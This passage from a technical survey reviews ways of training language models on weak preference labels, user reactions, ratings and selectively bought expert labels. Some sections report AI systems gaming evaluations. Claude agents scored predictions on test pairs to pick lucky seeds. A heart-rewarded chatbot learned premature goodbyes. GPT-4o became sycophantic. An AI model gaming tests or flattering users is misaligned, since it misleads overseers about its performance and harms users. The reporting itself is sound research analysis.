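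The claim that small-model labels match human ones rests mainly on scores from reward models. Two other reward models led to the same conclusion, but all three could share a bias with OPT-125M, such as favoring longer responses. GPT-4 compared the policies directly and preferred each about equally often, but on only 100 prompts per policy, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. The evidence that the small model's labels are better than human ones is weaker. Over five further random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Tao and Li also report no policy trained on the labelled part alone, so the share of the gap recovered is unknown.

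OPT-125M's labels also worked better than GPT-4's for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. A small trained labeller can learn what one group of annotators liked, whereas a prompted judge has to work from written instructions. Training a labeller therefore makes sense when a developer's preferences are unusual or hard to write down. Saving money is a weaker reason than it was in 2024, because open-weight judges are now cheap.

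### Weighting pseudo-labels by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, follow up on this work. They keep every pseudo-label but multiply the loss on each pair by

weight = 2p − 1

where p is the labeller's probability for the response it favours. A pair at 0.55 gets a weight of 0.1, and a pair at 0.95 gets 0.9. If the labeller's probabilities are accurate, this is the same factor by which random errors shrink the majority's lead in the exchange rate. Weighting also avoids having to choose a threshold. Over six comparisons it averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for training on only the most confident 30% of pairs.

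Afzali and colleagues also train the labeller as an ordinary reward model instead of with DPO. This raised its average agreement with human labels from 54.9% to 64.8% and halved the training time. However, when they ran Tao and Li's procedure, it matched only 52.1% of HH-RLHF labels, far below the 60.6% that Tao and Li reported, so they may be comparing their method with a weak version of the earlier one.

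In the main tests, the labeller was trained on human labels for 30% of the pairs, then labelled the other 70% for the policy. OPT-125M labelled for the OPT policy, and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled for the Qwen policy. The scores below are win rates against a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, as judged by a separate reward model.

| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, 30% human | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, 30% human |
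|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted labels won seven of the eight comparisons. In another test on HH-RLHF, labels on 20% of the pairs gave 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for all the human labels. The method also beat training the policy directly on the labelled part at every split tested, the comparison that matters most to someone who already has those labels.

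These are single runs, and the human baseline is unstable. For OPT-1.3B on both parts of HH-RLHF, it ranges from 64.4% to 71.9% across the paper's comparisons, which do not all use the same number of labels. That spread is wider than most of the gains. Each policy also started from a model fine-tuned on the responses that its own labels preferred, so two win rates may have different reference points. A head-to-head comparison of the Qwen2.5-7B policies avoids this problem, and there the reward model scored the weighted policy's responses higher on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets.

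The method did badly on new responses. Afzali and colleagues had the labeller judge responses that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy generated throughout training. The policy's win rate on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when an existing reward model replaced the labeller. On summaries it was 46.2%, below the starting model, compared with 66.9% with the reward model. The labeller had learned from a fixed set of older pairs, and the new responses looked different. A developer who collects on-policy data would therefore need to keep buying some labels to update the labeller.

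Confidence weighting gives limited protection against systematic errors in the clean set. The researchers mixed mislabelled harmful examples into the labeller's training data. When they raised the share of these examples from 5% to 20%, the policy's win rate on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it.

### Weak teachers and stronger reward models

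Using a 125-million-parameter model to label data for a 13-billion-parameter policy is a case of weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues studied this problem and got poor results on reward modelling. Tao and Li object that accuracy on noisy human labels is a questionable measure, and that the quality of the trained policy's responses matters instead. The two findings are compatible, since Lee and colleagues also got equally good policies from less accurate reward models.

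More recent accuracy figures look better, at least when models are tested on the dataset they were trained on. Across six preference datasets and two model families, Le and colleagues found that large reward models trained on a small model's labels averaged only 1.01 points below fully supervised ones in this setting. On other datasets they trailed by 6.37 points, but the weak labels caused only 1.15 points of that. The rest came from moving to a new dataset, which also hurt models trained on clean labels.

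Burns and colleagues had improved results on language benchmarks with a modified loss that favors the large model's own confident predictions, but when Le and colleagues tried it, the same-dataset gap widened to 1.56 points. They got better results by penalizing changes to the model's internal representations, which was meant to preserve what it learned in pretraining. With this penalty, the large model beat full supervision by 0.11 points on the same dataset and trailed it by 5.45 points on others. The penalty added about 14% to the training time in one representative run.

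Results are worse when the teacher is much weaker than the student. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a newer 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, and the best method recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a fully supervised student.

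They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which reached 97% in five days for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, resembles a label model. The method estimates how the teacher's error rate varies from pair to pair, combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's own preference, and trains the student on the result. It then repeats the estimate with the better student.

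The 97% is probably too high. The agents could score their predictions on the test pairs as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out the correct labels of individual pairs. The best method carried over to mathematics and programming tasks that the agents had not worked on. But when Wen and colleagues tried the label-model method on production preference data with Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's preferences on those pairs were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences in the wrong way, since they only tried asking for a one-word choice between A and B.

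## Using ratings, ties and user reactions in place of comparisons

The labels discussed so far all indicate which of two responses is better, whether they come from a rule, a judge or a trained model. People also judge responses in other ways, such as clicking thumbs-up, rewording a question, or copying an answer and editing it. Most of these signals cost the developer almost nothing, but each lacks part of the information a comparison would provide.

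| Signal | What it tells the developer | What it omits | How it can enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded preference | Which response is better, and by how much | Whether raters use the scale alike | A loss with one band of score differences per grade |
| Tie | Neither response is clearly better | Whether both are good or both bad | A soft label of 0.5, or the middle band |
| Skipped comparison | Almost nothing | Whether the rater was unsure, tired or unqualified | Usually left out, which assumes that skipped pairs resemble the rest |
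| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval of one response | Any alternative, and the users who do not react | A single good or bad example |
| Edit | A version the user liked better | Faults the user did not notice or bother to fix | A pair, with the edited version preferred |
| Repeated request | The first answer probably failed | Whether the answer or the request was at fault | A bad example |
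| Click on one of several suggestions | Which suggestion attracted the user | Whether it proved useful, and which others the user noticed | A pair, with the clicked suggestion preferred |

Ties and skips need to be recorded separately, because a rater who cannot follow two proofs has given no evidence that they are equally good. On the seven-level scale that Afsharrad and colleagues use, the middle level covers both "about equal" and "unsure".

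### Graded preferences and ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not include ties, so the developer has to either drop them or count each one as half a vote for each side. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and the reward model learns a score difference of 1.10. If the developer splits the ties, A wins 65% of the votes and the difference is 0.62.

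The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues treats a tie as a score difference too small for the rater to report. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let t be a threshold that training learns along with the scores. With three possible answers, the probabilities are

P(B better) = σ(−t − d)

P(tie) = σ(t − d) − σ(−t − d)

P(A better) = 1 − σ(t − d)

The votes in the example fit exactly when d is 0.77 and t is 0.97. A seven-level scale has three thresholds on each side of zero, and "slightly better" covers the band between the first and second. In earlier methods, the developer chose such numbers. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin of up to 3 from the score difference, so that strong preferences needed a wider gap. Others multiplied the loss by up to 3 for strong preferences, or turned the grades into soft labels between 0.65 and 0.95.

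With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and HelpSteer2 labels, the ordinal reward model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 points for the Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference in points may come from the models scoring on different scales. Bradley-Terry scores can keep growing after the model orders its training pairs correctly, whereas the ordinal loss penalizes large thresholds, which also restrains the scores.

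The advantage over the earlier methods for graded labels is less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues made twelve comparisons, using two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. Their symmetric version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, beat the best of the three earlier methods in seven of them. It was also better at predicting the grade itself, coming within one level on 72.5% of 448 test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best earlier method, whose thresholds were fitted after training.

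### Learning from one response at a time

A thumbs-up comes without the rejected response that DPO needs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use an average over many responses in place of the missing one. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method first measures how far training has raised the probability of a response:

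r = log(policy probability / reference probability)

The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the first section. The value of a response and the loss are then

v = λ_good · σ(β(r − z)) for a response marked good

v = λ_bad · σ(β(z − r)) for a response marked bad

loss = average of (λ − v), with the λ that matches each label

β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ weights set how much good and bad examples count. If r is 5, z is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, a thumbs-up gives a value of 0.60 and a loss of 0.40, and a thumbs-down on the same response gives a loss of 0.60. Training therefore raises r after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. Moving the policy away from the reference in a crude way also raises z, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good responses. Computing z exactly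 would require sampling many new responses. In practice, the training program estimates z by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

A label that strongly contradicts the policy has little effect in KTO, because the value curve flattens at both ends. If β(r − z) is −4 for a response marked good, the curve's slope is 0.018, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss used in DPO and reward models. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but it also reduces the effect of correct labels that are hard for the policy to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean comparisons, and recommend KTO for noisy comparisons and for feedback that already comes as good-or-bad labels.

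The researchers tested KTO mostly on existing comparisons, marking each preferred response as good and each rejected one as bad. It matched or beat DPO in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test with Mistral-7B, they kept a single response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, while a DPO model trained on all the pairs won 60.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the results show no clear difference between the models, though KTO used far less data. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised the weight of the rest.

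However, those labels were better than ordinary thumbs-ups because each came from somebody comparing two responses. The tests show that the loss can work without paired data, but they provide little evidence about how informative casual clicks are. Later work has extended KTO to other settings, including diffusion language models (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025) and code (*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, 2026).

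### Sorting unpaired responses with a threshold

Many developers also have responses that nobody has rated, such as question-and-answer data collected for fine-tuning. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* presents a method, SSPO, that sorts them into winners and losers with the help of a few labelled pairs:

1. Score every response by its average log-probability per token under the policy.
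2. Use the labelled pairs to estimate how the scores of winners and losers are distributed.
3. Choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors, counting winners below it and losers above it.
4. Mark each unpaired response above the threshold as a winner and the rest as losers.
5. Train on the pairs and the pseudo-labels together, with the threshold standing in for the missing opponent. For a winner the loss is −log σ(score − threshold), and for a loser the sign of the difference is reversed.

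The threshold moves as the policy changes. At the start, only the real pairs have any weight, and their weight gradually falls to their share of the data.

The method's theory assumes that scores are independent, that winners score higher on average, and that both distributions are sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal curve. The theorem shows that one threshold can then separate all winners from all losers with high probability, provided the two averages are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, the proof requires a gap of about nine standard deviations. If both distributions are normal, scores that order 75% of pairs correctly have a gap of about one standard deviation, and even the best threshold would mislabel about 32% of single responses. The paper presents the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and the method has to work with overlapping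 scores. The method also uses one threshold for every prompt, although any particular answer tends to be less probable when the prompt is open-ended.

The main experiment used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs) and 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a dataset of instructions and answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. The other methods include DPO, KTO and the self-training loop of He and colleagues.

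| Model | Best other method, 1% of pairs | SSPO, 1% | Best other method, 10% of pairs | SSPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 |

Mistral did better when trained with SSPO on 611 pairs than with any other method on ten times as many. With Llama, SSPO gave no advantage with 1% of the pairs. On MT-Bench, SSPO was about level with the best alternatives for both models. The method also requires a guess at the share of winners among the unpaired responses. Changing that guess from 50% to 10% or 90% lowered Mistral's score from 30.0 to just under 26, still well above the alternatives.

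Some of the gain may come from imitating good answers rather than from sorting them. In one example in the paper, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step format as an UltraChat answer. Training on all the UltraChat answers as winners would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also doesn't show how close SSPO comes to training on all of UltraFeedback's labels.

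### Who reacts

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 600 of them are good. Users click thumbs-up on 5% of the good answers and thumbs-down on 1% of the bad ones. The developer sees 30 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 88%, although only 60% of the answers were good.

If the developer knew the two reaction rates, they could easily correct for them. Each thumbs-up stands for 20 pleased users and each thumbs-down for 100 displeased ones, so 30 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs represent 600 pleased users and 400 displeased ones. But the developer can't work out these rates from the clicks alone. They would see the same counts if 882 of the 1,000 answers were good and 3.4% of both pleased and displeased users reacted.

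The developer can correct for this by paying raters to judge a random sample of answers, including those that drew no reaction. With a sample of 200, the developer can estimate the share of good answers to within about seven percentage points, and from that work out the reaction rates. This assumes that raters and users agree on what makes a good answer. A cheaper correction uses the topic or the user's past behaviour to predict how likely each user is to react, and gives more weight to reactions from users who seldom react. It assumes that pleased and displeased users with the same profile react equally often, which is not true in the example.

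KTO's weights do not correct the bias either. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting them so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With 30 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs, each bad example would get a weight between 5 and 7.5 if each good example had a weight of 1. These weights balance the training data regardless of the true share of good answers.

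For training, the variation in reaction rates matters more than their average. If pleased users were always five times as likely to react as displeased ones, a reward model that predicts thumbs-up against thumbs-down would overstate every response's log-odds by log 5, or about 1.6. Its ranking would stay correct. The ranking goes wrong when some kinds of response get more reactions than others of equal quality.

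### Training a chatbot on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on user reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users can give a message a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained the model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart, treating every message without one as a negative example. Messages with hearts made up 10% of the training set, far above their natural rate.

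The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested three versions on live users, using at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
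|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the policy's tone became more cheerful. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye too early, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

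The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it penalised some justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal. Removing unsafe examples with a classifier barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead, although safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness, which should stop most of the needless goodbyes.

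### Learning from the next message

Most users never click a rating button, but many write a second message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these messages in WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of real conversations. Users rarely praise an answer. When they give negative feedback, they reword the request, say that the answer is wrong, say how to fix it, or ask for something it left out. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini classify each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on the responses that had received feedback. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's own answers to randomly chosen prompts from the same collections. A GPT-4 judge gave the scores below.

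| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini answers, LMSYS | 6.37 | 28.9 | 6.02 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini answers, WildChat | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |

Training on user feedback did not change Vicuna's score on the short questions of MT-Bench and lowered it on the longer, harder ones of WildBench. Mistral started with much lower scores and improved, especially with WildChat data. Training on a stronger model's answers helped more in every column, so a developer who can do that gains little from user feedback.

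The labels were poor for at least two reasons. GPT-4o-mini assigned only 55.4% of hand-labelled messages to the correct one of the three classes. Praise was also a doubtful guide, because many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for going along. Liu and colleagues also used the content of the complaints, asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each answer as the user wanted. Training Vicuna on these rewrites instead of fresh answers to the same prompts raised its MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.68 with LMSYS data but lowered its WildBench score from 28.7 to 24.5.

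Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying the message at all. They run the model on the logged answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token, or piece of a word, the training signal is

log(probability with the next message) − log(probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. When the complaint is added to the prompt, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes them less likely in future answers. An unrelated message should barely change the probabilities and so have little effect on training.

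Training on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat raised Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.9 to 46.1, but lowered its score on hard math and coding prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, though its AlpacaEval gain was smaller, from 49.3 to 51.9. Two Olmo models gained about one point each. These results are better than KTO's on the same kind of data, but the models, benchmarks and selection of conversations differ, so the method may not be the only reason.

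Reading a user's message correctly does not help if the user has misjudged the answer. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used simulated users to test models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that trained every night on the day's apparent successes. In a shopping task, three of five runs collapsed because a classifier mistook polite resignation ("thank you for trying") for approval. A later version ignored messages that gave no clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 it did no better than a model that judged its own work. In a customer-service task, where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the examples selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

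### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing rewards. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable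 answers. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

Before release, the new version scored well on OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so a model that had learned in training to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would also do well in the trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations before release measured flattery, and the company went ahead with the launch because users had responded well.

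OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems of this kind, even when user trials look good, and that it will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on. Han and colleagues could predict hearts accurately, but they warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to model because they depend so little on any one response.

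## Choosing which pairs experts should label

Model judges share mistakes and user clicks can reward flattery, so a developer who can afford some expert labels must choose which pairs experts label. An expert label can correct a wrong weak label, and it can also teach a model something that applies to other pairs. Pairs that suit one purpose often do not suit the other, which explains some of the conflicting evidence on active learning.

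### Rules for a fixed budget

Suppose a model judge has labelled 10,000 pairs, 80% of them correctly, and the budget covers 500 expert labels. If experts check 500 random pairs, they correct about 100 errors and raise accuracy to 81%. If the developer can find 500 pairs on which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, experts correct 300 errors and raise accuracy to 83%. The expected gain from each label is the expert's chance of being right on that pair minus the judge's. Most of the errors remain in both cases, so large savings are possible only if a model learns from the corrections and applies them to other pairs.

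| Rule | Pairs the developer sends to experts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | A random sample | Most labels go to pairs that the weak source already gets right |
| Model uncertainty | Pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5 | Many are toss-ups, and confident mistakes stay hidden |
| Disagreement between sources | Pairs on which rules, judges or reward models give different answers | Errors that all the sources share stay hidden |
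| Likely error in the weak label | Pairs whose weak label fits badly with a model trained on all the weak labels | The model may have learned the weak source's bias |
| Coverage | Pairs spread over many topics and kinds of response | Easy pairs use up part of the budget |

Choosing pairs at random also gives a fair estimate of the weak source's noise rate, whereas a sample of suspicious pairs would make the source look worse than it is. Disagreement is easy to measure when several sources have already labeled the pairs, but Kohli found that even unanimous judges can be wrong.

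Statisticians use D-optimal design for coverage. It picks the set of comparisons that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all of a model's parameters. In a simple case with two unrelated topics, it maximises the product of the numbers of labels on each, so a 50:50 split of 100 labels scores 2,500 and a 90:10 split scores 900. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several recent adaptations to preference data, including one for DPO and one that also models how expert each labeller is.

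### Toss-ups that teach little

A reward model may predict a probability of 0.5 for a pair because people are split, as they might be over two equally good bread recipes, or because it has had too little relevant training. For example, it may not have learned to detect the error in one of two proofs. An expert label is far more useful on the proofs, because nearly every expert would choose the correct one. On the recipes, a second expert would contradict the first half the time, and training on a single hard label would push the scores of two equally good responses apart.

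To separate the two cases, a developer can train several reward models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. The amount that one label is expected to reveal about which of these models is right is

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If every reward model gives the first recipe a probability of 0.5, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of them give the first proof 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. A label on a close pair does help to measure an unknown score difference, but here the models already agree that the recipes' difference is about zero.

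### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction with a single reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from a version of HelpSteer2. Its last layer returns an uncertainty score that is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and rises as pairs become less familiar. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. Familiar pairs stay with the reward model even when the two responses are hard to rank, because the researchers expect a stronger judge to add little there.

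They compared this rule with sending experts the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Besides RewardBench, they used RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
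| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9% / 11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24% / 27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 43% / 44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing them also gave better results than choosing random pairs when processing time was equal. On RewardBench, the score was 90.6% after 540 seconds of processing uncertain pairs and 89.1% after 541 seconds of processing random ones.

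The advantage shrank when the researchers used the combined system to train policies. The policy scored 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, when about 18% of comparisons went to the judge. Choosing the judge's comparisons at random gave 28.5%, and using the reward model alone gave 28.1%. On MT-Bench, a policy trained with only 6% of comparisons sent to the judge at random tied for the best score.

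In this design the judge's answer replaces the reward model's, and the reward model is not retrained. The results therefore show that uncertainty is a good way to find likely errors, but not that uncertain pairs would make good training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their answers to the training set, but they did not test this.

### Checking the labels that fit worst

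A method from Microsoft does retrain the reward model on expert answers. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, describe a cycle that starts from a dataset with no labels:

1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then ranks the same pairs by the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on.
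3. The ranked gaps form a curve with two bends. Labels before the first bend are mostly right, and labels after the second are much less reliable.
4. The developer flips the worst-fitting labels without asking anyone. The cutoff mirrors the first bend, so if the gap there is 3, every label with a gap below −3 gets flipped.
5. People label the next group, starting from that cutoff. In the main experiments, each batch covered 4% of the pairs in the cycle.
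6. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the model-labelled pairs that fit well. The developer holds back doubtful pairs near the second bend, and holds back fewer of them in later cycles.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on this set, ranks all the pairs again and returns to step 4.

Repeating the human labels in step 6 keeps a few thousand of them from being outweighed by the many more model labels. Too much repetition makes the reward model overfit to the human-labelled pairs, and eight copies did worse than four. Buying the human labels over several cycles instead of all at once also improved results by up to 4.2 points. Very small batches brought no clear benefit, so the researchers recommend about two cycles.

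The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They simulated the annotators with the datasets' existing labels. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. They then used the resulting reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained new reward models on those labels, which raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

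The cycle ran on only a random quarter of each dataset. In HH-RLHF, people labelled 6% of about 161,000 pairs, or roughly 9,700, which is about one in four of the pairs in the cycle. Much of the saving came from using the final reward model to label the other three quarters of each dataset.

The method barely improved accuracy without human labels. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% before the first cycle to 75.7% after the fifth. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.2% without human labels and to 83.7% with them.

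Choosing the right pairs was not enough either. Human labels on the selected pairs gave only 75.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 76.0% on TL;DR after five cycles when the researchers neither repeated those labels nor held back doubtful pairs. With human labels on 6% of the data, RLTHF's accuracy gain was 15.9 times that of random choice on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times on TL;DR. But the random baseline apparently just mixed human labels into GPT-4o's, without repeating labels or holding back pairs, so the comparison supports the whole method and is only weak evidence for the selection rule.

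The ranking can also miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer responses, the reward model learns to do the same, so the wrong labels fit well and the ranking doesn't send them to a person. A correct label in favour of a shorter response then fits badly, and step 4 may flip it. In an early check, users review a small sample of well-fitting labels, under 0.1% of the data. This sample can reveal a major mismatch with the user's preferences but could easily miss a moderate bias.

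### The altered human labels

The claim that 6% to 7% of the labels can match full human labelling depends on what counts as a human label. Before the experiments, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as the ground truth both to simulate the annotators and to measure success.

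They made this change because both datasets contain many pairs that people mislabeled, and these look like the hard pairs that the method sends to people. Wrong answers on those pairs would spread through later cycles. The researchers think this would penalize the method unfairly, since annotators with fewer pairs to label should make fewer mistakes. To check the change, they used DPO to train policies on both versions of the labels. The table shows each policy's win rate in percent against a model with only supervised fine-tuning, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4,000 prompts. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

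| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Altered human labels on every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o labels on every pair | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o labels, plus altered human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |

The check supports the change on HH-RLHF, where the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR, the difference is within the margin of error. The judge was Claude, a language model, so the check is weaker evidence than a comparison judged by people would be.

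Even if the altered labels are better, they make the task easier. After the flipping, the "human" label on every training pair is the choice of one reward model. Another reward model can learn those choices much more easily than the answers of real annotators, who disagree with one another. The high test accuracy reflects this; in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, reward models trained on human labels reached only 72% to 76% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

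Real annotators would also be noisier than the simulated ones. The original labels differ from the altered ones on a quarter of HH-RLHF pairs, and probably on more of the hard pairs RLTHF selects. If a quarter of the answers were random errors, each label on a close pair would carry only a quarter of the information, and RLTHF would copy every error four times. Producing the altered labels also took a full set of human labels, the expense the method is meant to avoid.

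The experiment still shows that when annotators apply a consistent standard that differs from GPT-4o's, several thousand of their labels can move a reward model most of the way to that standard, which GPT-4o's labels cannot do alone. This fits Coyne's extension role, but it does not show that 6% of ordinary crowd labels can replace the rest. The study also has no reward model trained on the selected human labels alone, so nobody can calculate the share of the gap recovered.

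### The same sorting for robots

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) sorts weak labels in much the same way for simulated robot arms. Each "response" is a short clip of the robot's behaviour. A vision-language model, which matches images to text, marks the clip whose frames better fit an instruction such as "open a door" as the preferred one. A reward model then learns from these labels.

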